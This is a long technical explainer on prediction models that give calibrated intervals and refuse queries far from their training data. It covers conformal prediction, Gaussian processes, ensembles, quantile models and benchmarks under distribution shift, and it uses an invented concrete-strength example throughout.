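# Prediction models that give calibrated intervals and refuse queries outside their training range

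## A predictor that can give an estimate, an interval or a refusal

A numerical prediction model takes inputs describing a case and returns a number, such as the strength of a concrete specimen, the toxicity of a chemical or tomorrow's temperature. The builder trains the model on cases whose true values are known. The trained model then returns a number for any query in the right format, no matter how little the query resembles the training data, and the number alone does not show whether the data support it.

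For most queries, a more cautious predictor returns a point estimate and an interval that should contain the true value at a stated rate, such as 90%. If a query is too unlike the training data, the predictor refuses it and returns no estimate and no usable interval.

In an invented example, a model predicts the strength of concrete, in megapascals (MPa), from the mix recipe and the specimen's age. Its builders trained it on specimens up to 28 days old, and engineers now also query it about older ones.

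### What each output is for

The engineer uses the point estimate in a calculation and the interval to judge how far to rely on that calculation. If a slab needs 30 MPa and the interval runs from 35 to 47, the engineer can go ahead. If the slab needs 40, the same interval is a reason to crush a specimen in the laboratory. If the model refuses to predict, the engineer goes straight to that test or consults someone who knows old concrete.

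*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that can refuse queries as a predictor combined with a rejector. The system returns the prediction if the rejector accepts the query, and a rejection symbol otherwise. The paper distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies in regions where the model cannot capture the relation between inputs and outcome, either because outcomes vary a great deal for the same inputs or because the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection applies when the query is very different from every training example. Such queries can result from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, deliberate attacks or changes over time.

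An interval can deal with much of the ambiguity. Where outcomes scatter widely but the builder has measured the scatter, a wide interval describes the uncertainty accurately and is often useful. It cannot deal with novelty in the same way, because its width comes from errors that the builder measured on more familiar cases. A refusal rule can reject the year-old specimen, but for any specimen it accepts, the engineer gets only a single number that could be off by 2 MPa or by 20.

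Chemical regulators already make the two judgements separately. They use (quantitative) structure–activity relationship, or (Q)SAR, models to predict a substance's properties from its molecular structure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) provides guidance for this. An assessor first checks whether the substance lies within the model's applicability domain, the region of inputs in which the model's measured accuracy is taken to hold, and then checks the reliability of the individual prediction. A prediction clearly outside the domain should normally go no further, unless there is a valid justification, for example when nobody can run the experiment and the regulator still needs a number. Near the boundary, the decision depends on the reliability check. The two-step order is agreed regulatory practice with no experiment to support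 it, but the same reasoning applies to concrete.

### Origins

The parts of such a predictor are older than their combination. In 1970 C. K. Chow published an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should refuse, and showed how its error rate relates to its refusal rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates the idea to Chow's work in 1957. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction, the method that sets the interval, between 1996 and 1999 and first published it in 1998. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) traces its roots to Vovk's student years under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who was then studying what makes a finite sequence random. Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, with Vovk and others, added the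 "split" version, which needs less computation, in 2002. The applicability domain comes from chemistry. In November 2004 the OECD's member countries agreed on five pieces of information that should accompany a (Q)SAR model offered to a regulator. The third, in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), is "a defined domain of applicability". According to the explanatory note, this is needed because the models are reductionist, which limits the structures, properties and mechanisms for which they can predict reliably. The 2023 framework extended the scrutiny from models to individual predictions, because even a valid model can produce an unacceptable prediction.

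### Two meanings of "coverage"

The word "coverage" has two meanings because methods for intervals and refusals developed in different fields. In conformal prediction, it means the share of intervals that contain the true value. In selective prediction, where a model answers only some of its queries, it means the share of queries that the model answers. The plain names for these are *interval coverage* and *answer rate*.

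Suppose the concrete model receives 1,000 queries, answers 800 and refuses 200, and that 720 of its 800 intervals contain the true strength. Its answer rate is 80% and its interval coverage is 90%. A paper might call either figure "coverage", but improving one often worsens the other. According to the OECD framework, a narrower applicability domain generally improves measured performance, so a builder can often get better results on the answered queries by refusing more. Treating each refusal as an interval of unlimited width, which contains every possible value, also inflates interval coverage. In this example, 920 of the 1,000 queries would then count as covered, which raises the figure to 92%, and a system that refused every query would score 100%.

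Angelopoulos and Bates separate these quantities in an image-classification example with the same design. Their system flags an input as atypical if a score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns a set of plausible labels. The user sets a tolerance for each kind of failure. With tolerances of 5% and 10%, the calibration procedure looks for thresholds at which the system flags at most 5% of ordinary inputs and, among the rest, returns a set containing the right label at least 90% of the time. Both figures apply only to ordinary inputs, and calibration on ordinary data cannot show what share of truly atypical inputs the system catches.

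### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The simplest version of the method needs a trained model and some labelled cases that the training never touched, the calibration set. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in the following way, with α for the tolerated error rate (0.1 for 90% intervals) and n for the number of calibration cases:

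1. Train the model on one part of the data.
2. Run it on the n calibration cases and record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call this error q.
4. For a new query, add q to the model's estimate and subtract q from it. The two results are the ends of the interval.

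In the invented example, the builders hold back 99 specimens. The position is ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, and the 90th smallest error is 6 MPa. A new specimen with an estimate of 41 MPa therefore gets an interval of 35 to 47 MPa.

The builder must hold the calibration cases out of training because a model usually fits its training cases better than new ones. Errors on training cases would be too small, and so would q. Otherwise, the model can be of any kind, such as a regression line or a neural network. A bad model makes large errors on the calibration set, so its intervals are wide.

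### Why the interval contains the truth at the stated rate

The guarantee assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, so only chance determines which case comes last. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a fixed pool are too, which is why randomly splitting one batch of specimens into calibration and test cases makes the cases exchangeable.

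Suppose the 99 calibration errors and the error the model will make on the new specimen are ranked together from smallest to largest, with no two equal. The model was fixed before any of these specimens were used, so if the specimens are exchangeable, their errors are too, and the new error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true strength exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, which means its rank is 90 or less. The probability that the interval contains the true strength is therefore 90%.

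In general, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, the probability is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because k is rounded up. Ties can only raise it. Angelopoulos and Bates also give an upper bound of 1−α + 1/(n+1) when the errors have a continuous distribution, so the intervals are not wastefully wide in this sense.

The "+1" in the formula counts the new case, and it matters for small calibration sets. With 20 specimens, the 90% position without the "+1" would be the 18th smallest error, and the new error would fall at or below that with probability 18/21, or about 86%. The correct position is the 19th, with probability 19/21, or just over 90%. With fewer than nine specimens, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and only an interval of unlimited width can meet a 90% target.

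This guarantee is an average over the calibration sets that the builder might have drawn. The intervals from any one set have long-run coverage somewhat above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates report the exact distribution of this coverage, which is Beta with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For the 99 specimens, this gives a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the size they recommend for most purposes, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

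A more serious limitation is that the guarantee averages over the cases that arrive. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B, and prediction sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B. Those sets have 90% coverage overall. A guarantee that held separately for every possible input would rule this out, but no method can provide a useful one without further assumptions.

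### The year-old specimen

Suppose an engineer asks the concrete model about a year-old specimen, and the model returns 50 MPa by extrapolating its learned curve far beyond 28 days. The procedure adds and subtracts the same 6 MPa and returns an interval from 44 to 56 MPa. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the width is identical for every input because the score is the plain absolute error. Other scores let the width vary with the input, but that variation also has to be estimated from the available data.

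None of the 99 errors behind the 6 MPa came from a specimen older than 28 days. The rank argument requires the new specimen to be exchangeable with the calibration specimens, and the year-old specimen is not, because its age alone distinguishes it from them. Its true strength may still fall between 44 and 56 MPa, but the data give no probability for that. Ordinary validation would not expose the problem. If the builders test the intervals on further specimens from the same batch, about 90% of the intervals will contain the true strength, because those specimens are also at most 28 days old.

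### Three ways in which new queries can differ

The year-old specimen is one kind of departure from exchangeability. A builder needs to tell it apart from two others, because the repairs differ.

*Covariate shift with overlap* means that the mix of inputs changes, the relation between input and outcome stays the same, and the training data contain every kind of new input. Say 80 of the 99 calibration specimens were 7 days old and 19 were 28 days old, and a new customer sends only 28-day specimens. Nine calibration errors exceed 6 MPa. If all nine come from 28-day specimens, the 90% interval contains the truth for only 10 of those 19, about 53%, even though it does so for 90 of the 99 overall. The builder can correct the width by giving more weight to the 28-day specimens already in the calibration set.

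A query is an *extrapolation* when it falls in a region of inputs with no training data, as the year-old specimen does, so there are no examples there to reweight.

*Conditional shift* is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Suppose the cement supplier alters its product but the recorded recipe stays the same. Specimens with familiar recipes and ages are then weaker than the model predicts, and the calibration errors come from a material the plant no longer uses.

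Real changes mix the three. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a way to divide the resulting increase in error among them. In one example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts employment with 70% accuracy there and 61% accuracy in Maryland. The method constructs a shared population, weighted towards the kinds of people common in both states, and uses it to move from one state to the other in three stages. The first stage changes only the inputs, from the West Virginia population to the shared one. The second keeps those inputs but replaces West Virginia's relation between inputs and employment with Maryland's. The third changes the inputs from the shared population to the full Maryland population. The changes in average error at the three stages add up to the total. A large change at the first stage suggests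 reweighting the old data. A large change at the second suggests collecting new labels or recording more inputs, and one at the third suggests collecting examples of the people missing from the training data.

The stages do not match the three kinds of shift exactly. The last stage includes inputs that were rare in training as well as inputs that were absent, and Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two input stages is somewhat arbitrary. Their method also needs some labelled cases from the new population. The restriction to shared inputs is important because one can compare the old relation with the new only where both populations have data. The training data cannot show whether the relation learned at 28 days still holds for year-old concrete.

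### What a check on inputs can notice

A refusal rule usually has to act before anyone knows the true value, so it can catch only problems that show up in the inputs or in what the model computes from them.

| Kind of shift | Check on one query's inputs | Comparison of many queries' inputs with the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | No | Yes |
| Extrapolation | Yes, if the recorded inputs show the difference | Yes, on the same condition |
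| Conditional shift alone | No | No |

Under covariate shift with overlap, each query looks familiar and only the proportions have changed, so the shift can be detected only across a batch of queries. A detected shift is not necessarily harmful. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, in which every statistical test for a changed distribution was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in operation.

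The bottom row of the table follows logically. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any quantity computed from them, and a monitor of that quantity raises alarms exactly as often as before. The model's estimates and confidence scores are computed from the inputs, so monitoring them does not help detect a change that affects only the relation between inputs and outcomes. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club, spanning 11 years. When the test altered only the relation between loan features and repayment, the readings of four monitors (of the features, the model's scores, their entropy and the model's confidence) did not change at all in any time window. When it altered the features, the monitors responded. Solozobov presents the lack of change, which was inevitable, as verification of a structural limit.

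The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the relation "real drift". *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) adds the mixed case, in which both change. A monitor without labels can detect this case, but only through the change in the inputs. If the new cement arrived together with a new recipe, a check on recipes would raise an alarm, but the builder would not know from the alarm that the relation had changed too.

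The condition in the middle row, that the recorded inputs show the difference, is easy to overlook. If the plant did not record age, a year-old specimen would have the same inputs as any other with the same recipe, and a plain case of extrapolation would look like conditional shift. Whether the refusal rule can detect extrapolation therefore depends on which variables the plant chose to record before anyone trained a model.

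Detecting a pure conditional shift requires true outcomes, so someone has to crush specimens and compare the results with the predictions. But steady errors don't prove that the queries still resemble the training data. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) works out a case with one input and one outcome, in which the average input changes and the average outcome changes by exactly the amount that the unchanged relation between them implies. The distribution of conformal scores stays the same, so monitoring those scores doesn't reveal the change. The intervals also keep their coverage, so the change does no immediate harm.

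## Building the interval and testing it beyond the training data

Split conformal prediction gave every specimen in the concrete example the same margin of 6 MPa. Most other methods let the width vary between queries, and some widen the interval as the query moves away from the training data. Whether they widen it by the right amount depends on assumptions the builder cannot check against that data.

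The simplest alternatives make restrictive assumptions even for familiar queries. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026) describe two in *pintervals*, their guide to a software package. A parametric interval assumes a shape for the distribution of errors, such as a bell curve. A bootstrapped interval is built by resampling past errors. This method assumes that errors have the same distribution everywhere, and it tends to understate their spread.

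### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over possible functions (the prior) and narrows it using the training data. The builder specifies the prior through a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are correlated. For each query, the fitted process gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which combines uncertainty about the function with measurement noise. A 90% interval is μ ± 1.64σ.

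With a single noise-free training point and the common radial basis function kernel, the standard deviation σ at distance d from that point is s√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)), where s is the prior standard deviation and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. At a distance of one length-scale, σ is 0.80s. Doubling the length-scale would reduce σ for the same query to 0.47s. Far from the data, σ approaches s in both cases, and the mean returns to the prior mean.

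The interval therefore widens only up to a limit. If the concrete model were a Gaussian process with a prior mean of 35 MPa and a standard deviation s of 15 MPa (both invented), a year-old specimen far enough from the data would get an interval of about 10 to 60 MPa. That interval probably contains the true strength, but it is too wide to be of much use to the engineer. The distance at which the interval gets this wide depends on the kernel, which the builder can fit only to the younger specimens.

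### Ensembles of neural networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Each network returns a mean and a noise variance. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) gives the usual way to combine them. The ensemble's mean is the average of the networks' means, and its variance is the variance of those means plus the average of the noise variances. Bayesian neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at prediction time, produce many sampled networks that the builder can combine in the same way.

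Suppose five networks estimate the year-old specimen at 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 MPa, each with a noise variance of 9. The variance of the five estimates adds 2, so the total variance is 11 and the 90% interval runs from about 44.5 to 55.5 MPa. If the true value is 60 MPa, all five estimates are too low, and because they are so close together, the interval is too narrow to include it.

The members of an ensemble can agree with one another even outside the range of the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network of these units computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so in any direction the last piece continues indefinitely. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer networks of this kind quickly approach a straight line outside the training range. The ensemble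 members disagree there only if their lines happen to diverge. The behaviour of smoother units is harder to predict. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of one such type, GELU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens towards zero on one side and becomes linear on the other.

### Quantile models and decision trees

Quantile regression estimates the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, one model predicts the value that 5% of outcomes fall below, and another predicts the value that 95% fall below. To fit the quantile at level τ, the builder replaces squared error with the pinball loss, which adds τ for each unit by which a prediction is too low and 1 − τ for each unit by which it is too high. At τ = 0.95, a prediction that is too low adds 19 times as much loss as one that is too high by the same amount, so the loss is smallest when 5%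 of outcomes lie above the prediction.

The resulting band can be wide for a mix whose strength varies a lot and narrow for a consistent one. But it describes only the scatter of outcomes around the fitted function and doesn't allow for error in the function itself. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) found in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that bands from neural networks can contain the true value much less often than intended, even on data similar to the training data.

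Quantile models often use decision trees. A tree sorts cases by thresholds, such as "older than 21 days", and predicts from the training cases in the same group, or leaf. Beyond the last age threshold, age makes no difference, so a year-old specimen falls in the same leaf as a 28-day specimen with the same recipe and gets the same estimate and interval. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, behave the same way. So does NGBoost, which uses boosted trees to predict the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution.

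### Conformal wrappers

A builder can put conformal prediction on top of any of these models. Romano and colleagues combined it with quantile regression, in a method they called conformalised quantile regression (CQR). The builder fits a lower quantile model L and an upper one U on the training data, and then gives each calibration case, with inputs x and outcome y, the score

E = max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)}.

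The score is positive if the outcome falls outside the band, and equals the distance to the nearer end. Inside the band it is that distance with a minus sign. For a band of 36 to 45 MPa, a specimen that fails at 33 scores 3 and one that fails at 40 scores −4. The builder sorts the scores and takes the one at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, as before. With Q for that score, the interval for a new query is

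[L(x) − Q, U(x) + Q].

If Q, the 90th smallest of 99 scores, is 1.5, a new specimen with a band of 38 to 44 MPa gets an interval of 36.5 to 45.5 MPa. If the original bands were too wide, Q is negative and the adjustment narrows them. The rank argument for plain split conformal prediction still applies, because each case again has a single score. In a simulation with uneven scatter by Romano and colleagues, CQR and the constant margin both achieved about 91% coverage, but the average interval was 1.99 units long with CQR and 2.91 with the constant margin. CQR's intervals were also generally shorter than those of competing methods across 11 real datasets.

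Another wrapper divides each calibration error by the Gaussian process's σ, takes the usual quantile of these ratios, and multiplies it by the new query's σ.

None of the wrappers gains any information about old concrete. CQR takes the band that L and U extrapolate and moves each end by Q, which is calculated from specimens up to 28 days old.

### A benchmark with three levels of shift

Most comparisons of these methods split a dataset at random, so they test the intervals only on exchangeable cases. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets in which some physical variable could plausibly change between training and use. The target coverage was 95%, slightly higher than in the concrete example.

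| Dataset | Quantity predicted | Training side under hard shift | Test side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing ratio up to 25% | 40% |
| CCPP | Output of a power plant | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% |
| Yacht | Resistance of a hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Naval | Wear of a gas-turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
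| C-MAPSS | Remaining life of a jet engine | One type of fault | That fault and a new one |
| Air Quality | Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The first of the three levels was a random split within the training side. At the second level, soft shift, each case went to the training side with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.5z)), where z is the shift variable measured in standard deviations from its mean. A case one standard deviation below the mean had an 82% chance, and a case one standard deviation above had an 18% chance. Both sides still covered the whole range, so on most datasets this was covariate shift with overlap. C-MAPSS and Air Quality were exceptions because their shift variable was not an input to the model.

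The third level, hard shift, uses the split in the table. On the first five datasets, the model has to extrapolate. On the last two, the training and test inputs overlap heavily, but a new fault or winter weather changes the relation between inputs and outcome, so these are conditional shifts. The Concrete dataset is a real version of the invented example, with 281 specimens older than 28 days in its test set.

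### The interval score

Lawal and colleagues ranked the methods by the interval score, or Winkler score. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) credits it to Dunsmore in 1968, Winkler in 1972, and Gneiting and Raftery in 2007. For an interval from l to u, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Lower scores are better. At 90%, α is 0.1 and the factor is 20. An interval of 35 to 47 MPa scores 12 if the true strength is 45, and 12 + 20 × 3 = 72 if it is 50. At the benchmark's 95%, the factor is 40.

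The factor of 20 means that a forecaster minimizes the total penalty with a 90% interval that leaves 5% of outcomes on each side. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the penalty on every query, but removes 20 times as much on each query whose true value lies above the interval. The two effects balance when one query in 20 lies above, and the same reasoning applies to the lower end. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts this with a simple count of hits, which doesn't penalize needless width.

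### Results under each level of shift

The table gives averages over the seven datasets for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval. The twelfth, a weighted form of CQR, refused 85% of hard-shift queries. Width is relative to the full range of the predicted quantity.

| Method | Interval coverage, random split | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
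| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted-tree quantiles | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
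| Split conformal (boosted trees) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| CQR (boosted trees) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |

With a random split, the conformal methods had interval coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset, as expected from theory. Some other methods fell short of the target coverage even on this split, and boosted-tree quantiles fell short by the most. Under soft shift, average coverage dropped by a few points for most methods, but coverage in the worst group of each dataset was usually 5 to 10 points below the average. On Concrete, Yacht and Naval, the groups were bands of the shift variable, so the misses were concentrated where the queries were furthest from the bulk of the training data.

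Under hard shift, average interval coverage fell to between 40% and 75%. Extrapolation reduced coverage far more than conditional shift did. Across the 11 methods, coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two conditional-shift datasets, where the sensor's intervals became less accurate as winter arrived. The two Gaussian process methods have the best averages in the table, but their results varied widely between datasets. The conformal version's intervals contained every true strength on Concrete but only 32% of the true values on Yacht.

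The typical error of the point estimates under hard shift was 1.4 times its random-split level on CCPP, 3.6 times on Concrete and 70 times on Yacht. Intervals tended to lose more coverage where these errors grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across methods and datasets. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) But the most accurate methods did not have the most reliable intervals. Split conformal prediction, NGBoost and the quantile forest had the smallest errors under hard shift, yet their intervals contained the true value only 40% to 55% of the time, because the widths did not grow with the errors.

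No method had the best interval score on more than two of the seven datasets, and a statistical test found no systematic difference in their rankings (p = 0.63). Split conformal prediction on boosted trees scored best on Concrete, even though its estimates cannot change with age beyond the trees' last age threshold. This is possibly because concrete gains strength slowly after the first month, so a constant estimate is less harmful there than on Yacht, where resistance rises steeply with speed.

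### Three mechanisms of failure

The Energy dataset shows most clearly that tree-based models' predictions stop changing beyond the training range. Heating load rises with the glazing ratio, and the training data included ratios only up to 25%. When Lawal and colleagues tested the models at 40%, the quantile forest and CQR predicted an average load of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%. The observed average was 25.4, and the deep ensemble, which continued the upward trend, predicted 24.5. The tree-based methods' intervals contained between 2% and 4% of the true values, with or without a conformal wrapper, because the wrapper's margin was calculated from buildings on which the trees had been accurate. On the Yacht dataset, the intervals from every tree-based method contained none of the true values.

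A Gaussian process's kernel determines both whether its intervals contain the true values and whether they are narrow enough to be useful. With the default kernel, the intervals contained every true value on Naval, but they were on average 1.99 times as wide as the quantity's full range, so the smallest and largest recorded values would have been more informative. On Energy, the same kernel's intervals contained only 8% of the true values. Switching to a Matérn kernel raised coverage on Energy to 48% but lowered it to 80% on Naval, where the intervals were still 1.39 times as wide as the range.

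Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's intervals were too narrow and contained 60% of the true values, but they were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error. Multiplying every width by a suitable constant could in principle fix the coverage without changing which intervals are wider. The constant is difficult to find without outcomes from the new region, and Lawal and colleagues did not test whether one fitted to the training data would work there. No constant would make the tree-based widths informative, because their correlation with error was about zero for split conformal prediction and 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree quantile methods.

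### Why tuning did not help

Each method has settings, such as the kernel of a Gaussian process or the depth of a tree. Builders usually choose them by trying several on a validation set from the same source as the training data. Lawal and colleagues did this for every method, mostly with eight candidates, and compared the chosen settings with the defaults across 280 combinations of method, dataset and random repeat. The improvement in interval score on the validation set had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the improvement on the random test split, 0.40 with the improvement under soft shift, and 0.04 with the improvement under hard shift. The tuned settings beat the defaults in 59% of cases on the random split, 58% under soft shift and 49% under hard shift.

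Two kernels can fit the same data from young concrete about equally well and give very different intervals at one year. A validation set of young specimens can only show which kernel fits young specimens better. This comparison is still useful under soft shift, because the training data cover the region being predicted. Reweighting the validation cases, as is done for covariate shift, does not help with extrapolation, because none of them comes from the new region.

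Tuning had no benefit on average, but it had large effects on individual datasets. It made the interval score of the conformal Gaussian process 419% worse on Naval and 60% better on Energy. Lawal and colleagues advise builders who expect extrapolation to report results for several kernels or architectures instead of one tuned configuration. A builder could also fit the model to only the younger specimens in the training data and validate it on the oldest, which would at least favor settings that extrapolate over a short distance. The benchmark used random validation sets, so it provides no evidence on how well this works.

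### How far the benchmark generalises

The drop in interval coverage under hard shift is too large to be an artifact of the set-up, and it has a clear cause on all five extrapolation datasets. The finding that no method is better than the others is weaker, because a test on seven datasets has little power and could easily have missed moderate differences. Each dataset has only one shift variable and one threshold, so the results don't show how quickly the intervals degrade as the gap between training and test data widens. Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests. The training sets had at most 3,000 rows, and Lawal and colleagues tested only the 95% level.

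The benchmark also leaves out TabPFN, a newer type of model. It is a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables so that it can predict from a new table without further training. According to *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), its second version returns a full probability distribution for a numerical outcome, from which a builder can read an interval. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that the calibration of such models holds only for tasks that resemble the synthetic tables closely enough. Like a Gaussian process's prior, this resemblance is an assumption about the problem's underlying structure, and nobody can check it for old concrete using young specimens.

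### Evidence from materials science and images

In several studies of materials, uncertainty estimates did not keep up with errors outside the training data. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the energy of carbon structures from their atoms' positions. They built four kinds of ensemble with 100 members each, then stretched and compressed the crystals and compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations. As the structures left the training data, disagreement within the ensembles at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For diamond, most of the calculated energies lay more than one standard deviation from the ensemble's mean, whereas about a third should if the errors are normally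 distributed.

The cause of this overconfidence is uncertain. The networks used units whose output levels off for large inputs, and Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that these units had saturated, which would make all the members respond alike. They found saturated units in extreme structures, but also in familiar ones. SchNet, a more modern design that represents atoms and their neighbours as a graph, showed the same overconfidence.

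In *Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks with Shallow Ensembles*, Vinchurkar, Abdelmaqsoud and Kitchin (2025) report a more favourable result, also with SchNet. They added a form of ensemble that takes little compute, and often found higher uncertainty for classes of molecules and materials that were absent from training. This does not contradict the carbon results, because an interval can widen enough to mark a query as unfamiliar and still be much too narrow to contain the true value, as the deep ensemble's intervals were in the engineering benchmark.

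Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, tested the repair that Lawal and colleagues left open. They trained models to predict the formation energy of compounds, leaving out every compound that contained fluorine in one run and iron in another. They adjusted the uncertainty estimates to match the errors on familiar compounds, then applied the same adjustment to the omitted ones. This sometimes improved the estimates and sometimes made them worse. No fixed adjustment could suit both elements, because the errors grew far more for fluorine than for iron. For one network, the average error rose from 0.037 eV per atom on familiar compounds to 0.064 on iron compounds, but from 0.036 to 1.091, or about 30 times as large, on fluorine compounds. Dale and colleagues chose fluorine because earlier work had found it difficult and iron because it had been easy, so these are extreme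 cases.

Gustafsson and colleagues had found a similar pattern in images. In one test, they trained and calibrated networks to count cells in synthetic microscope images containing 50 to 150 cells, then tested them on images containing 1 to 200. An ensemble's interval coverage fell from about 90% to 59%. Coverage fell with each increase in the mismatch between training and test counts. On six real-world datasets with a shift such as a change of country or hospital, none of the five standard methods, including conformal intervals, reached the 90% target.

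### Designing the test

A builder should keep the random split because it catches ordinary mistakes. Randahl and colleagues note that if interval coverage on that split misses the target by more than chance allows, the scores are not exchangeable. With 99 calibration specimens and 300 test specimens, random variation in the two samples gives coverage a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points around 90%, so chance could easily explain a result of 87% but would be very unlikely to explain 75%.

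The second test splits the data along the variable that will change in use. The builders of the invented model have no specimens older than 28 days, but they can train and calibrate on 7-day specimens and test on 28-day ones. If the intervals fail that test, there is little reason to trust them for much older specimens. A pass is weaker evidence, because the age increases fourfold from 7 to 28 days but thirteenfold from 28 days to a year.

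Sometimes no single variable describes the change. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped materials by similarity of atomic structure and held out one cluster at a time. Together with other ways of holding out unusual materials, this gave 1,375 test tasks. They argue that random splits overstate accuracy because materials datasets contain many near-duplicates. Their uncertainty metrics measure how closely the uncertainty estimates follow the actual errors, but not how often an interval contains the true value, so a builder who uses their splits should also measure interval coverage.

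Near-duplicates are also a problem within ordinary engineering data. In C-MAPSS, each engine contributes a row for every operating cycle. Lawal and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the calibration set: whole engines, or random rows, which puts cycles from the same engine in both training and calibration. The models predicted new cycles more accurately for engines in the training data than for new engines, so the random rows produced margins that were too small. Interval coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 percentage points lower, and up to 12 points lower in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals were also 10% to 30% narrower, so a model builder who looked only at width would have preferred them. For concrete, the equivalent precaution is to keep all the specimens from one pour together when splitting the data.

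The results should include the overall interval coverage, the coverage of the worst group, the average width and the interval score, because any one of these can mislead on its own. Under soft shift, NGBoost had the best average rank on the interval score despite an interval coverage of 81%, because its intervals were so narrow. The score also has no finite value for an interval of unlimited width, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) scores only finite intervals and reports the share of unlimited ones separately. A builder whose model can refuse queries should likewise report its answer rate separately. A group's coverage is informative only if the group has enough cases, and Lawal and colleagues ignored groups with fewer than 15.

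Only strengths measured at one year can test the full step from 28 days to a year. A small sample is enough to reveal a failure as large as the benchmark's. If the intervals contained the true strength of 90% of year-old specimens, the probability that 14 or fewer of 20 randomly chosen specimens would fall inside their intervals would be about 1%.

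## Refusing by distance from the training data

The year-old specimen received an interval of 44 to 56 MPa because the procedure never compared its age with the ages in the training set. A distance-based refusal rule makes that comparison by calculating a single number for how far the query's inputs lie from the training data. It refuses the query if that number exceeds a threshold. Builders can choose among several distance measures, which often give conflicting results.

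In a simplified version of the invented example, age is the only input, and the training set has 50 specimens aged 7 days and 50 aged 28 days. Three new specimens are aged 18, 29 and 365 days.

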